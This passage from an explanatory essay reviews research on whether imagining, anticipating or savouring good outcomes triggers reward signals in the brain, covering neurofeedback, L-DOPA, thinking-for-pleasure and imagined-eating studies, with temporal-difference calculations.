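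Researchers often use hypothetical money for practical reasons. In *BOLD responses in reward regions to hypothetical and imaginary monetary rewards*, Miyapuram, Tobler and colleagues note that a scan can require hundreds of trials, which may leave only about 5p of real money for each. *Differential effects of real versus hypothetical monetary reward magnitude on risk-taking behavior* reports that early studies found no difference between real and hypothetical money, but more recent ones suggest that the two can affect choices and brain activity differently, especially when the amounts are large. In some tasks, people made less impulsive choices when the money was real. Imagined money may therefore activate some of the same brain regions as real money but have less influence on what a person does.

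### When an instruction creates a reward

Past rewards are a less plausible explanation for reward signals when a meaningless picture becomes the goal. In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) used abstract fractal images that participants saw only once. An image that matched the goal counted as a success but brought no material reward. Participants used these images to learn which actions to take, and the images produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that involve dopamine.

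*Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, an earlier version of the work, compared the images with familiar rewards and found that people learned from both in similar ways. Those who learned better from goals also did better on a separate test of executive function, the abilities that let people hold a goal in mind and act on it. The published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, proposes that representations in the prefrontal cortex influence how deeper reward circuits respond, which could let people learn from almost any outcome they have decided to treat as a goal.

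An image that someone has never seen can't have acquired value from earlier rewards. Its effect depends on the person knowing that it counts as a success, so learned, abstract knowledge must affect a signal that drives learning. Upstream generalisation requires this kind of influence. The salt experiment is similar, because the cue's history can't explain its sudden appeal there either.

Borrowed value can still explain the result if it attaches to success in general. People have years of experience in which following instructions and reaching goals brought praise, marks or pay. Once they know that a particular fractal means success, they can infer its value from that experience. The participants also saw the fractal appear and learned from it that they had succeeded, so they were not only imagining a good outcome.

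Brain activity that looks like a response to reward may also be a response to reaching a goal. In most decision experiments, people try to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by sometimes asking participants to pick the worst option. Both choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the instruction than on how rewarding it was. The researchers also found distinct signals of expected reward.

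The same issue affects the experiment with acquaintances. Dabas and colleagues told participants to look for the person who would bring a pleasant scene, so every birthday greeting also meant that the participant had chosen well. The ventral striatum could have responded to this success even if the greeting gave no pleasure, and the success might also have made participants like that person more. A response that lasts the whole eight seconds fits imagining somewhat better than success, because participants knew they had succeeded as soon as they read the sentence. But the scanner's signal is slow, and satisfaction can last several seconds.

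Reversing the instruction for half the participants would help distinguish between these explanations. Those participants would have to find the person who brought unpleasant scenes, so a broken bike would count as a success. Their ventral striatum activity would then rise for broken bikes if it reflects success at the task, or for birthday greetings if it reflects the pleasantness of what they imagined.

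### Did anyone repeat the same thought for long enough?

None of these studies could test for extinction, because none repeated the same pleasant thought often enough with nothing rewarding after it. In the experiment with acquaintances, the 96 trials drew on 129 scenes, so participants mostly imagined each scene once. Towards the end, 29 participants had to imagine some pleasant scenes again, but on average only about four or five times in total.

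The people in those scenes did recur, an average of 24 times each, as each participant divided 96 imagined meetings among four acquaintances. The preference for the high-reward people persisted without any real reward. This isn't the repetition test, though, because each new scene could bring new borrowed value. For example, an ice cream on a hot day is still appealing after a birthday greeting has lost its appeal.

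The model fitted to the choices could not have detected extinction. It treats every pleasant rating as a reward of 1, so the value it assigns to a person stays high as long as the ratings do. If a thought becomes less pleasant with repetition, the change should appear first in the ratings, and detecting it would require ratings of the same scene over many repetitions. Dabas and colleagues worry that learning from imagination continues without correction from the outside world. If the pleasure of imagining derives from real rewards and learning continues normally, the absence of those rewards should eventually provide that correction.

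Benoit and colleagues had participants imagine the same meeting repeatedly and told them to add detail each time. But three repetitions are too few for borrowed value to disappear. With a learning rate of 0.2, about half of it would remain after three unrewarded occasions, enough to make a neutral place more appealing.

*Re-Imagining the Future* also studied people imagining the same future events repeatedly. Activity in the right hippocampus fell with repetition, while participants rated the events as slightly more detailed but judged that the core of each event had stayed the same. Activity may have fallen because the brain had less work to do in building the scene, and the fall does not show whether the scene became less pleasant. A repeated daydream can also keep gaining detail, which might slow any loss of interest.

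*Between Thoughts and Actions* (Mendelsohn, Pine and Schiller, 2014) came closest to an extinction experiment, but participants imagined a hand movement rather than a good outcome. Eighteen people imagined moving their right hand while a scanner measured activity in a motor area in real time. Each time activity rose over two consecutive measurements, the participant heard a "ding" and earned three Israeli shekels, a little under a dollar. Participants met this standard on about 25 percent of measurements while imagining movement, and would have met it on about 8 percent while counting backwards. A person can therefore earn real rewards for a purely mental action.

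The payments then stopped, and the participants imagined the movement another 45 times. Each time, they saw a pattern that had earlier predicted winning money, one that had predicted losing it, or a new one. The motor area remained active with all three. The wider network of regions involved in imagining movement, including parts of the striatum, was more active with the pattern linked to winning than with the one linked to losing.

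Forty-five unrewarded repetitions would be enough to reveal extinction at many learning rates. But the researchers compared activity between patterns and did not test whether it declined from the first unrewarded trial to the last. The participants had also been told to imagine the movement, so they would have continued even if it no longer seemed worthwhile. Extinction would show as a drop in how often they chose to imagine it when they were free to think about something else.

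## Anticipation, dopamine drugs and voluntary control of reward regions

Most participants in those scans imagined events that nobody had promised them, but people can also enjoy looking forward to good things that really are on the way, such as a holiday they have booked. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, called this pleasure "savouring" and its unpleasant counterpart "dread".

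Loewenstein asked 30 students how much they would pay now to obtain or avoid various outcomes, either immediately or after a delay of up to ten years. On average, they would pay more for a kiss from a film star in three days than for one immediately. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock in a year than to avoid an immediate one. Ordinary discounting predicts the opposite in both cases, because it assumes that delayed outcomes matter less. The students' answers about gaining or losing money did fit ordinary discounting.

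Savouring can explain the kiss if the days of waiting have a value of their own. Suppose the kiss is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9 per day. The last day of waiting brings 0.3 of pleasure, the day before it 0.21 and the day before that 0.147. A kiss in three days is then worth

0.147 + 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.729 × 1 ≈ 1.31

An immediate kiss is worth 1, and a kiss in three days would be worth only 0.73 without savouring. If the value that savouring adds keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each earlier day, three days is the best delay, and a kiss in ten days is worth about 0.83.

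A prediction error can't explain this preference. Without savouring, being promised a kiss produces a positive error, but waiting for it produces none. The value rises from 0.729 to 0.81 the next day, so the error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729, which is zero. The pleasure of each day's wait therefore has to enter the temporal-difference formula as r, the term for reward signals. If thoughts of the kiss had only value borrowed from the kiss itself, the learner would take the kiss at once, because each day of delay multiplies its value by 0.9.

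Savouring therefore seems to favour answer (c), in which thoughts themselves trigger reward signals. Loewenstein chose the kiss partly to exclude other reasons for waiting, since a three-day delay is hardly more useful for preparing than a one-day delay, and the kiss is equally scarce either way. But the survey was small and its choices were hypothetical. Economists also infer utility from what people choose, and it need not correspond to a signal that the brain learns from.

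Loewenstein cites several studies that found similar evidence for dread using real shocks, and one in which rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one. Rats waiting for a shock also have a raised heart rate and blood pressure, which suggests that the wait itself can be punishing.

Waiting for something good isn't always pleasant. Kumar, Killingsworth and Gilovich (2014), in *Waiting for Merlot*, suspect that people enjoy waiting for an experience, such as watching comedy sketches, more than waiting for a new gadget, which tends to make them impatient. Vichiengior, Ackermann and Palmer (2025), in *When waiting makes sense*, note that researchers still know little about the mental mechanisms involved.

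### Good news and the wait that follows

Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *The value of what's to come*, built savouring into a learning model and looked for it in the brain. They scanned 39 heterosexual men waiting to see whether they would get a picture of an attractive woman. On each trial, the men knew the chance of a picture, from 5 to 95 percent, and the length of the wait, from 1 to 40 seconds. They could choose to find out whether the picture was coming at once or only at the end of the wait.

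The men preferred to find out the outcome, and more strongly so when the wait was longer. A learner that valued only the pictures would have had no preference, because the choice changed neither the outcome nor the wait.

Savouring alone doesn't explain this, because it gives finding out early and waiting to find out the same average value. Suppose seeing the picture is worth 1, the chance of seeing it is 50 percent, and looking forward to it when sure of seeing it is worth 0.4 over the whole wait. Someone who finds out at once gets 1.4 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.7. Someone who doesn't find out until the end savours half as much, which is worth 0.2, and gets an average of 0.5 from the picture itself, which also adds up to 0.7.

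Iigaya and colleagues proposed that surprise amplifies savouring:

weight of savouring = base weight + C × |prediction error|

The vertical bars mean the size of the error, ignoring its sign, and C sets the strength of the effect. If the base weight and C are both 1, good news in the example produces an error of 0.875. Savouring is then worth 1.875 × 0.4 = 0.75, and finding out is worth (1 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.875 on average, compared with 0.7 for keeping the secret. A longer wait leaves more savouring to amplify, so the preference for finding out grows.

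Savouring and surprise strengthen each other in this model, because the model calculates the error from a value that includes savouring. In the example, savouring grows without limit as C approaches 5. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that such runaway anticipation could contribute to addiction and gambling.

Three brain regions matched different parts of the model. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that reflected how much people liked someone they imagined meeting, followed the predicted savouring throughout the wait, and did so more closely than it followed the picture's expected value. Activity in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons followed the prediction error when the news arrived. It rose with the value of the news and fell with the value the men had expected, as a prediction error should. The ventral striatum showed no significant link with the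 error.

The hippocampus responded to surprising news and stayed more active after good news than when the men had chosen not to be told. Its activity was also more strongly linked to that of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in men whose choices implied more amplification (correlation 0.37). Since the hippocampus helps people picture the future, the men may have been imagining what they were about to see. Iigaya and colleagues did not control what the men thought about, but informal reports of excitement during the wait fit this idea.

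The model also offers a third explanation of why animals seek signals that don't affect their food, which is that good news makes the wait more rewarding. Iigaya and colleagues prefer this to the idea that information is rewarding in itself, because people avoid early news about unpleasant outcomes. If the same applies to thoughts in general, a brief prediction error might make a later train of thought more rewarding, as well as updating its value. However, the men were actually about to see a picture, and the scans show only a correlation between brain activity and a model.

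### Imagining holidays on a dopamine drug

*Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* (Sharot, Shiner and colleagues, 2009) tested whether dopamine changes how people value what they imagine. Sixty-one healthy people first rated how happy they would be on holiday in each of 80 places, such as Greece or Thailand. They then took a placebo and imagined next year's holiday in half of the places, spending six seconds on each. Next, 29 of them took L-DOPA, a drug that the body converts into dopamine, while the other 32 took a second placebo, and everyone imagined holidays in the remaining places.

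The participants returned the next day, when the drug had left their bodies. Those who had taken L-DOPA now expected more pleasure from the places they had imagined under the drug than from those they had imagined under the placebo. The group that took two placebos showed no such difference. When choosing between two places they had originally rated equally, participants whose ratings had risen more under L-DOPA more often chose the one they had imagined under the drug. The increase in ratings appeared only for places participants chose, and they made no real bookings.

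Raising dopamine with a drug while people imagined a holiday changed how good they later expected it to be. The drug was assigned at random, so this is evidence of causation that a scan can't provide. The change also outlasted the drug, so it can't just reflect a good mood at the time of rating.

It is less clear what the drug changed. Sharot and colleagues suggest that L-DOPA may have strengthened learning from the brief pleasure of imagining the places, made people want the places more, or strengthened the memory of pleasant associations. They doubt that it made imagining more pleasant, because none of their measures of feeling changed while the drug was active.

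All of these explanations are compatible with borrowed value. If picturing Greece brings back value from real holidays, extra dopamine could help attach more of that value to Greece. Researchers supplied the extra signal, as they did when they stimulated sleeping mice as a place cell fired, and in both experiments the place gained value. A brain can evidently learn from dopamine that coincides with a thought, but these experiments don't show that the thought alone produces enough dopamine for learning.

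The experiment also lacked a group that took L-DOPA and read the names without imagining anything. If that group's ratings had risen just as much, the drug would have made people value whatever they had recently paid attention to. Participants imagined a holiday in each place only once under the drug or placebo, so the experiment can't show whether the extra value would last after repeated disappointment.

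### Raising midbrain activity by thought

People can also learn to change midbrain activity without a drug. In neurofeedback training, a person in a scanner watches a display of activity in one part of their own brain while trying different thoughts. MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, used this method to train people to raise activity in the ventral tegmental area.

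*Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area using real-time fMRI* (Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues, 2018), a reanalysis of 19 participants, describes the procedure. Participants tried to motivate themselves for 20 seconds at a time with encouraging phrases, images or memories. In other periods, they counted backwards in fours as a baseline. During training, a thermometer on the screen showed activity in the ventral tegmental area, updated every second. Participants also did the task without it before and after training.

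Before training, people's attempts to motivate themselves didn't reliably raise activity in this region. After training, they could raise it even without the thermometer. MacInnes and colleagues also tested groups that received no feedback, false feedback or feedback from the nucleus accumbens, and none of these groups sustained activity in its target region. Duke Today's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016) reports that some participants imagined parents or coaches encouraging them, while others imagined their efforts succeeding.

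So a thought can activate a region full of dopamine neurons when no reward or cue for a reward is present. If that activity is a reward signal, the result is what answer (c) predicts, and the imagined coaches resemble Byrnes's imagined approval. But then it is odd that people needed training, since someone who responds to imagined approval thousands of times a day should be able to do so on request. Byrnes could reply that the response to imagined approval is too weak for a scanner to detect, or that trying to feel motivated is different from enjoying approval.

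The activity may also not have been a learning signal, because a prediction error that lasted 20 seconds would require expected value to keep rising the whole time. In *Signals of anticipation of reward and of mean reward rates*, Viviani, Dommes and colleagues (2020) separated changes in expectation from steady rewards by paying people either 1 or 20 cents for each correct response. A cue showed the rate, and the payments then arrived as expected. The ventral striatum responded when expectations changed, while the midbrain was more active throughout the well-paid periods. Sustained midbrain activity can therefore reflect a general sense that effort is worthwhile.

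Training also rewards the thoughts it is supposed to test. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) treats the thermometer display as a reward that reinforces whichever mental strategy raises it. A participant might keep imagining a coach because the thermometer has been rising, even if the thought itself isn't rewarding. The test without the thermometer included only five attempts at self-motivation, far too few to see whether people would abandon the thought once the display stopped rewarding it. Senior author Alison Adcock told Duke Today that the team had not tested whether the training changed behaviour.

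In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain* (2013), participants raised midbrain activity by imagining rewarding scenes before they had received any feedback, and accurate feedback then improved their control. Romantic or sexual imagery worked best, according to *Voluntary Control of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a summary of the experiment by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. These results suggest that imagining some pleasant scenes activates the midbrain without training. But the experiment compared imagining with resting, which takes less effort. Counting backwards is a stricter comparison because it also takes effort.

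Hellrung and colleagues combined data from 59 people in two such experiments. They measured how much each person's ability to raise midbrain activity without feedback changed after training. The average change was close to zero in every group and didn't differ significantly between people who saw accurate feedback and those who saw a reversed display. Individuals varied widely, and those who improved most also showed larger increases in activity in brain regions involved in deliberate control.

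People can also learn to lower this activity. In *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults*, a randomised trial with people at risk of gaming disorder, participants given real feedback reduced activity in the ventral tegmental area more than those given sham feedback. Their midbrain response to gaming cues afterwards also tended to fall further, but this difference was not statistically significant. Cravings fell by a similar amount in both groups.

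Feelings are a poor guide to whether the training has worked. Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center* quotes MacInnes as suggesting that activity in the ventral tegmental area may come with no clear feeling. *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood* found that people's belief that they had succeeded explained the effect on their mood, and suggests that this effect may not require real success. A person who feels better after imagining a coach may simply be pleased because they believe they did well.

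### Training before a vaccination

A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026 tested whether such training could have effects outside the brain. Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues randomly assigned 85 healthy people to three groups, as described in an earlier version of the work, *Upregulation of Reward Mesolimbic Activity via fMRI-Neurofeedback Improves Vaccination Efficiency in Humans* (2024). Thirty-four trained to raise activity in the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens, 34 trained on brain networks unrelated to reward, and 17 had no training. Everyone then received a hepatitis B vaccine.

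Among the trained participants, those whose activity in the ventral tegmental area rose more across training tended to produce more antibodies. The correlation was 0.31, so the change in activity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in antibody production. The researchers found no link between antibody production and activity in the nucleus accumbens, responses to the feedback display, or several measures of general motivation.

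The trial's comparison between groups does not support a causal effect. Antibody levels did not differ significantly between the groups, as Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026) also notes. Activity in the ventral tegmental area rose in both trained groups, but not significantly more in the group that trained on it. Random assignment therefore did not produce the difference in brain activity needed for a causal test, and the remaining correlation could have an unmeasured cause. Talma Hendler, one of the senior authors, however, told the Guardian that the trial showed the effect "in what seems to be a causal manner", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Positive Thinking Might Boost Your Immune System's Responses to Vaccines*.

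On each attempt, participants chose one of four mental strategies they had prepared, and they later described what each involved. In the last session, high activity in the ventral tegmental area was associated with strategies that involved positive expectation or excitement about events. High activity in the nucleus accumbens was associated with love, social content, positive feeling and calm. These associations were weak and the analysis was exploratory. The results suggest that expecting something good activates the ventral tegmental area more than feeling good does, which is at least as consistent with a signal about future value as with a reward signal.

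### Pictures of food with and without juice

If thinking of something pleasant were enough to activate the reward system, a picture of delicious food might activate it too. Sambuco and Versace (2026) tested this with 23 people in *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*. Participants saw photographs of food in red or yellow frames. One colour meant they could have some orange juice, and the other meant they would get none. The researchers used the same pool of photographs for both colours and swapped the colours between participants. They also showed erotic, gruesome and neutral pictures.

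The nucleus accumbens responded strongly to food pictures that signaled juice but not significantly to those that didn't, although participants rated the two sets as equally pleasant. Even the erotic pictures produced no significant response. The nucleus accumbens also responded more strongly on trials in which the person went on to accept the juice.

This is evidence against the idea that pleasant mental content automatically activates the nucleus accumbens. It fits borrowed value well, since a food picture in the wrong frame predicts nothing and should produce no positive prediction error. It also makes it more likely that some responses to imagined rewards in other experiments came from expecting a real reward.

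But people may look at a picture of food without imagining its taste, particularly after seeing 30 food pictures in a frame that signals no juice. Sambuco and Versace didn't ask participants to imagine eating the food, and they showed each photograph for only two seconds. In the experiment with imagined acquaintances, by contrast, participants spent eight seconds imagining each scene and then judged how pleasant it was.

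Only the food pictures that promised juice required participants to make a decision, so some of the response could reflect preparing to choose. But the response was larger before juice that participants accepted than before juice they declined, and both required a decision, which suggests that preparing to choose is not the full explanation. Real juice may also have made everything else in the session seem dull by comparison, which Sambuco and Versace say further experiments should test.

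Reward signals could also appear outside the nucleus accumbens. The erotic pictures raised activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that tracked savouring in the men waiting for a picture. Byrnes places the innate reward circuitry mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Sambuco and Versace did not analyse. A fairer test would ask people to imagine eating the food shown in both kinds of frame and make a decision after each. If the nucleus accumbens still responded only when juice was coming, imagining would have added little to the prediction of a real reward.

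### Separating the thought from the expected reward

Sharot and colleagues raised dopamine with L-DOPA and found that people placed more value on a holiday they had imagined. MacInnes and colleagues used neurofeedback to change how people thought and found that midbrain activity rose. These experiments intervened at different steps between thought and learning, and neither shows that a thought raises dopamine enough to change what a person wants.

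Researchers could test whether voluntarily raising midbrain activity produces learning by showing trained participants one neutral place name while they raise that activity and another while they count backwards. If participants preferred the first name the next day, and people trained with false feedback did not, the activity would probably have caused the preference. The two groups would have to feel equally successful, because pleasure at doing well could also make people prefer the name.

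Researchers can also stimulate the nucleus accumbens directly. *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* (2025) reports that aiming ultrasound at this region in 26 healthy adults changed its response to expected rewards and how participants learned from rewards. Using the same method before people imagine meeting acquaintances could show whether the region contributes to the change in liking or is merely active at the same time.

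None of these methods alone removes the expectation of a real reward. The men in Iigaya's experiment were waiting for real pictures. Someone who imagines next year's holiday in Greece may start to think they will go, and L-DOPA could have strengthened that expectation. Even a person picturing an encouraging coach may come to expect success at whatever they do next.

Repeating the L-DOPA experiment with a real prize would measure this influence directly. Before imagining each holiday, participants would learn whether they could win a trip there in a prize draw, and they would later rate how likely they were to visit. If the drug raised the value only of places in the draw, its effect would depend on expecting a real reward. If it raised the value of the other places just as much, without making a visit seem more likely, expectation could not explain the result.

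## What thinking about good outcomes does to behaviour

If pleasant thoughts trigger reward signals, people should daydream about success all day instead of working, and should learn never to think about debts, illness or danger. Few people live like that, and any theory in which thoughts are rewarding has to explain why.

Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises a similar problem about perception. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, because you have to panic and run. If the visual cortex learned from reward, it would learn not to recognise lions, and eventually one would eat you. Alexander concludes that some parts of the brain learn from reward, but the parts that work out what is true do not. He thinks the boundary is blurred, because turning your head to check whether a yellowish blob is a lion is both an action and a way of finding something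 out. Most people would turn and look, but people who suspect they are behind on their taxes may dread opening their budgeting program.

Alexander doesn't discuss daydreams, but his argument extends to them. Choosing what to think about resembles turning one's head, so reward should shape it too. The problem also arises for borrowed value, since the learner in the cake loop was at first drawn to imagining cake. But the problem is harder for answer (c), because that learner's attraction faded, while an attraction based on triggered reward signals could last.

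### How weak the reward would have to be

Byrnes describes the reward from imagined approval as a faint echo of the real thing, so real rewards might outcompete imagined ones. But thoughts are always available, while real rewards take time and effort.

Suppose the thought of cake triggers a reward signal of 0.3, which makes endless daydreaming worth about 1.42 to someone sitting idly, as calculated earlier. Real cake is worth 1, and the person can fetch it as often as they like. If each trip takes four steps, fetching cake for ever is worth 0.9³ ÷ (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.12, so the person should get up. If each trip takes eight steps, fetching is worth only 0.84, so daydreaming is better. If the imagined signal is reduced to 0.03, daydreaming is worth 0.14, and fetching cake is better only if each trip takes 20 steps or fewer. The weakness of imagined rewards therefore better explains why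 people go to the kitchen than why they study for years.

Hunger and pain make daydreaming less attractive. A hungry person who imagines cake stays hungry. If hunger gives a reward of −0.2 per step and each two-step loop of daydreaming gives 0.3, the net reward per loop is −0.1. This argument applies equally to borrowed value, because hunger is a real punishment under either theory.

Byrnes also thinks that people learn early in life to distinguish idle fantasies from workable plans. Plans lead to real rewards more often, so they come to seem better. Fantasies keep a little value because they sometimes turn into plans. Borrowed value is enough to explain this, though Byrnes believes fantasies often bring reward signals as well. A plan can also be motivating without being enjoyable, since people can want something without liking it. The explanation is therefore compatible with what Erin Westgate,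 a psychologist who studies thinking for pleasure, says in an article from the University of Florida (2021), which is that people claim to enjoy planning but don't when researchers test it.

### Why people still think about bad things

In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), the third essay in his *Valence series*, Byrnes argues that wishful thinking is limited because the brain's world model learns by predicting upcoming sensory input. If people could believe whatever felt good, they might keep opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash. Instead, seeing an empty wallet corrects the belief, even when the correction is unwelcome.

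Some of Alexander's readers thought ordinary reward learning could explain this without a separate system for beliefs. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, but being eaten is much worse, so a learner that maximizes long-term reward should learn to see it. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander answers with someone who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but won't sell until retirement. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and misreading the arrow would never lead to punishment, yet nobody hallucinates green arrows. Alexander allows that the visual system might be unable to learn such a specific mistake without damaging the rest of vision, but the example shows that later punishment can't be the whole explanation for accurate perception.

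The wallet argument applies to beliefs, but it doesn't solve the problem of daydreaming. A person can imagine a full wallet without believing it is full, so finding it empty doesn't contradict the daydream.

Desires can also influence beliefs indirectly, by directing attention. Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent. They can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the top 50, and their world model will then learn from those stories. Similarly, people find it easier to work out how to open a coconut they want to eat than to list the ways their own design might fail, because thinking about success makes them want to continue and thinking about failure makes them want to stop. People therefore do avoid some bad thoughts, roughly as the objection predicts. They do this less when mistakes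 have quick consequences. For example, few people fool themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they would get wet if they were wrong.

Anxiety seems to work in the opposite direction. A parent whose child has missed a curfew may imagine an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, although none of these thoughts is rewarding. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which he compares to an itch. You may reject one unpleasant thought about an itchy arm, but the itch keeps your attention there, so the next thought is about the arm too. In a comment that Alexander reprints, Byrnes also suggests that part of the visual system receives its own teaching signal, which rewards it for noticing anything scary or exciting. Noticing a lion would then be rewarding for this part of the brain, even as the rest learns to stay away from lions.

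Another reader proposed that a possible lion might be more frightening than a visible one, so that looking brings relief. Ordinary prediction errors can produce this effect. If uncertainty has a value of −0.9 and knowing the worst has a value of −0.5, finding out gives an error of 0.9 × (−0.5) − (−0.9), or +0.45. Thinking a worry through could be reinforcing for the same reason, at least when it settles the question.

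Someone who believes that thoughts have only borrowed value can accept all these explanations of why people think about bad things. The explanations make answer (c) more plausible by removing an objection to it, but they aren't evidence for it.

### Alone with nothing to do but think

The objection assumes that people would choose pleasant thoughts if those thoughts were rewarding. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) tested how much people enjoy thinking when they have nothing else to do. In most of their 11 studies, students sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without their phones, and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six studies, average enjoyment was 5.12 on a nine-point scale, near the midpoint. Most participants found it hard to concentrate, and 89 percent rated their mind-wandering at or above the midpoint.

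In another study, 15 participants sat at home and thought, while 15 others read, listened to music or used the internet. The thinkers rated their enjoyment at 3.20 on average and the others at 6.87. Across seven studies, people who first spent a few minutes planning what to fantasise about enjoyed themselves no more than those who didn't, with averages of 4.97 and 4.94.

In the best-known study, participants could press a button to give themselves an electric shock. They had already felt the shock, and 42 of them had said they would pay to avoid another. During 15 minutes alone, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women in this group shocked themselves at least once. One man did so 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred a shock.

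Fox, Thompson and colleagues point out in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014) that 57 percent of these participants never pressed the button and only 17 percent pressed it more than twice. A shock presumably lasts a second or two, so almost everyone spent nearly all of the 15 minutes thinking.

Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, investigated why people choose to shock themselves when asked to think for pleasure. They adjusted the shock until each participant found it slightly painful, then ran four experiments with 254 people. In one, participants could choose between buttons for a weaker, familiar, stronger or random shock, and 89 percent shocked themselves. Among other participants, who had tried every shock beforehand, 80 percent did. Someone who only wanted to escape thinking could have pressed the mildest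 button, but many participants tried them all. In a third experiment, 88 percent shocked themselves even though one of the buttons did nothing.

Their last experiment tested the effect of pleasant thoughts. Some participants listed eight pleasant thoughts, which then appeared on a screen one at a time. Others listed eight unpleasant ones, and a third group had no topics. Pleasant thoughts improved people's mood and unpleasant ones worsened it, but the proportion who shocked themselves, 59 percent overall, didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants pressed the shock button most often in the first few minutes, when boredom should have been lowest, and many said afterwards that they were curious. Eder and colleagues conclude that the shocks themselves attracted people, so pressing the button is a poor measure of how bad thinking feels.

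The general finding that people prefer doing something to just thinking seems more reliable. FORRT's *Just think*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists two attempts, both successful. But people can prefer music to thinking without finding thinking unpleasant. Eder's participants rated the time alone as slightly pleasant in three of the four experiments, and in the fourth every group did except the one with unpleasant topics.

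People also enjoy thinking more than they expect to. In *Thinking about thinking* (2022), Hatano and colleagues had students predict how much they would enjoy sitting alone with only their thoughts, then had them do it. Across six experiments, the students enjoyed it more than they had predicted, though still only moderately. This is hard to explain under any theory considered here, because people have had a lifetime to learn how rewarding their own thoughts are. The students' predictions may draw on beliefs about boredom instead of the learned values that guide behaviour. If such predictions do guide behaviour, people may avoid thinking because they underestimate how much they would enjoy it.

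These results show that pleasant thoughts are usually less rewarding than a phone or a book. They rule out a strong, easily produced reward from thinking, but not a weak one. Steering one's thoughts also takes effort, which could cancel a small reward. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to make up a pleasant scene and experience it at the same time, and Westgate says that thinking for pleasure takes practice. Outside the laboratory, people's minds drift for between 30 and 47 percent of their waking hours, according to Scientific American's *Living in an Imaginary World*. Much of this drifting happens without effort while people are doing something else, so studying it may be a better way to find rewarding thoughts than asking people to enjoy their thoughts in a bare room.

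### Fantasies that reduce effort

If imagining success gives people part of the reward in advance, they may work less for the rest. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) describes four experiments in which people imagined either an ideal future or something less rosy. Those who imagined an ideal future had less energy afterwards, measured partly by systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort. In the last experiment, students who imagined the coming week going wonderfully felt less energetic than those who imagined it neutrally, and accomplished less that week.

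A reward signal triggered by daydreaming could explain this, because work has less of an advantage if daydreaming also brings reward. But pleasant scenes also relax people, and relaxation lowers blood pressure whether or not it involves a reward signal. A fantasy of a perfect week may also make success seem certain or leave out the obstacles, so that effort seems unnecessary, which would be a change in belief rather than an effect of reward.

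Borrowed value could explain a lasting effect if people register rises in value more than drops. Otherwise the drop when the fantasy ends would cancel the earlier gain.

The content of the fantasy probably matters too. Some people in the neurofeedback training described earlier raised midbrain activity by imagining a coach urging them on or their own efforts succeeding. Those scenes include effort, whereas a fantasy of a perfect week may not. An experiment could test whether this difference matters by having people imagine either working for a goal or already having it, matching the scenes for pleasantness, and then measuring how long they work.

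### Eating in the imagination

Experiments on imagined eating come closer to the repetition test, because participants picture the same pleasant event many times. In *Thought for Food*, Morewedge, Huh and Vosgerau (2010) found that people who repeatedly imagined eating a food then ate less of it. In the first of five experiments, participants imagined 33 repetitive actions. One group imagined putting 33 coins into a laundry machine, another imagined putting in 30 coins and eating three M&Ms, and a third imagined eating M&Ms almost every time. All of them then received a bowl holding 40 grams of M&Ms. According to National Geographic's *Curb those food cravings by imagining yourself eating lots of food*, people who had mostly imagined coins ate about 4 grams, and people who had imagined many M&Ms ate about half as much.

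The effect was specific to the imagined food. Imagining sweets, for example, did not reduce how much cheese people ate. Participants wanted less of the food they had imagined, but they didn't find it less tasty.

Morewedge and colleagues call this habituation, in which a response weakens with repetition, as when the fifteenth chocolate appeals less than the first. If they are right, imagined eating partly engages a process that real eating engages, as we would expect from answer (b). But extinction could produce the same pattern. Imagining each M&M brings to mind a taste that doesn't arrive, so the value of going after M&Ms should fall, while a real one should taste as good as before. Habituation to a food normally wears off within hours, whereas an extinguished value should stay low for longer. Measuring how much people eat the next day would therefore help to separate the two explanations,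 though extinguished responses also partly return after a break.

Neither explanation requires the imagined food to be rewarding. If imagining food did trigger a reward signal, the experiments would suggest that the signal weakens with repetition. That would help defend answer (c) against the daydreaming objection, but it would undermine the answer's claim that such rewards last.

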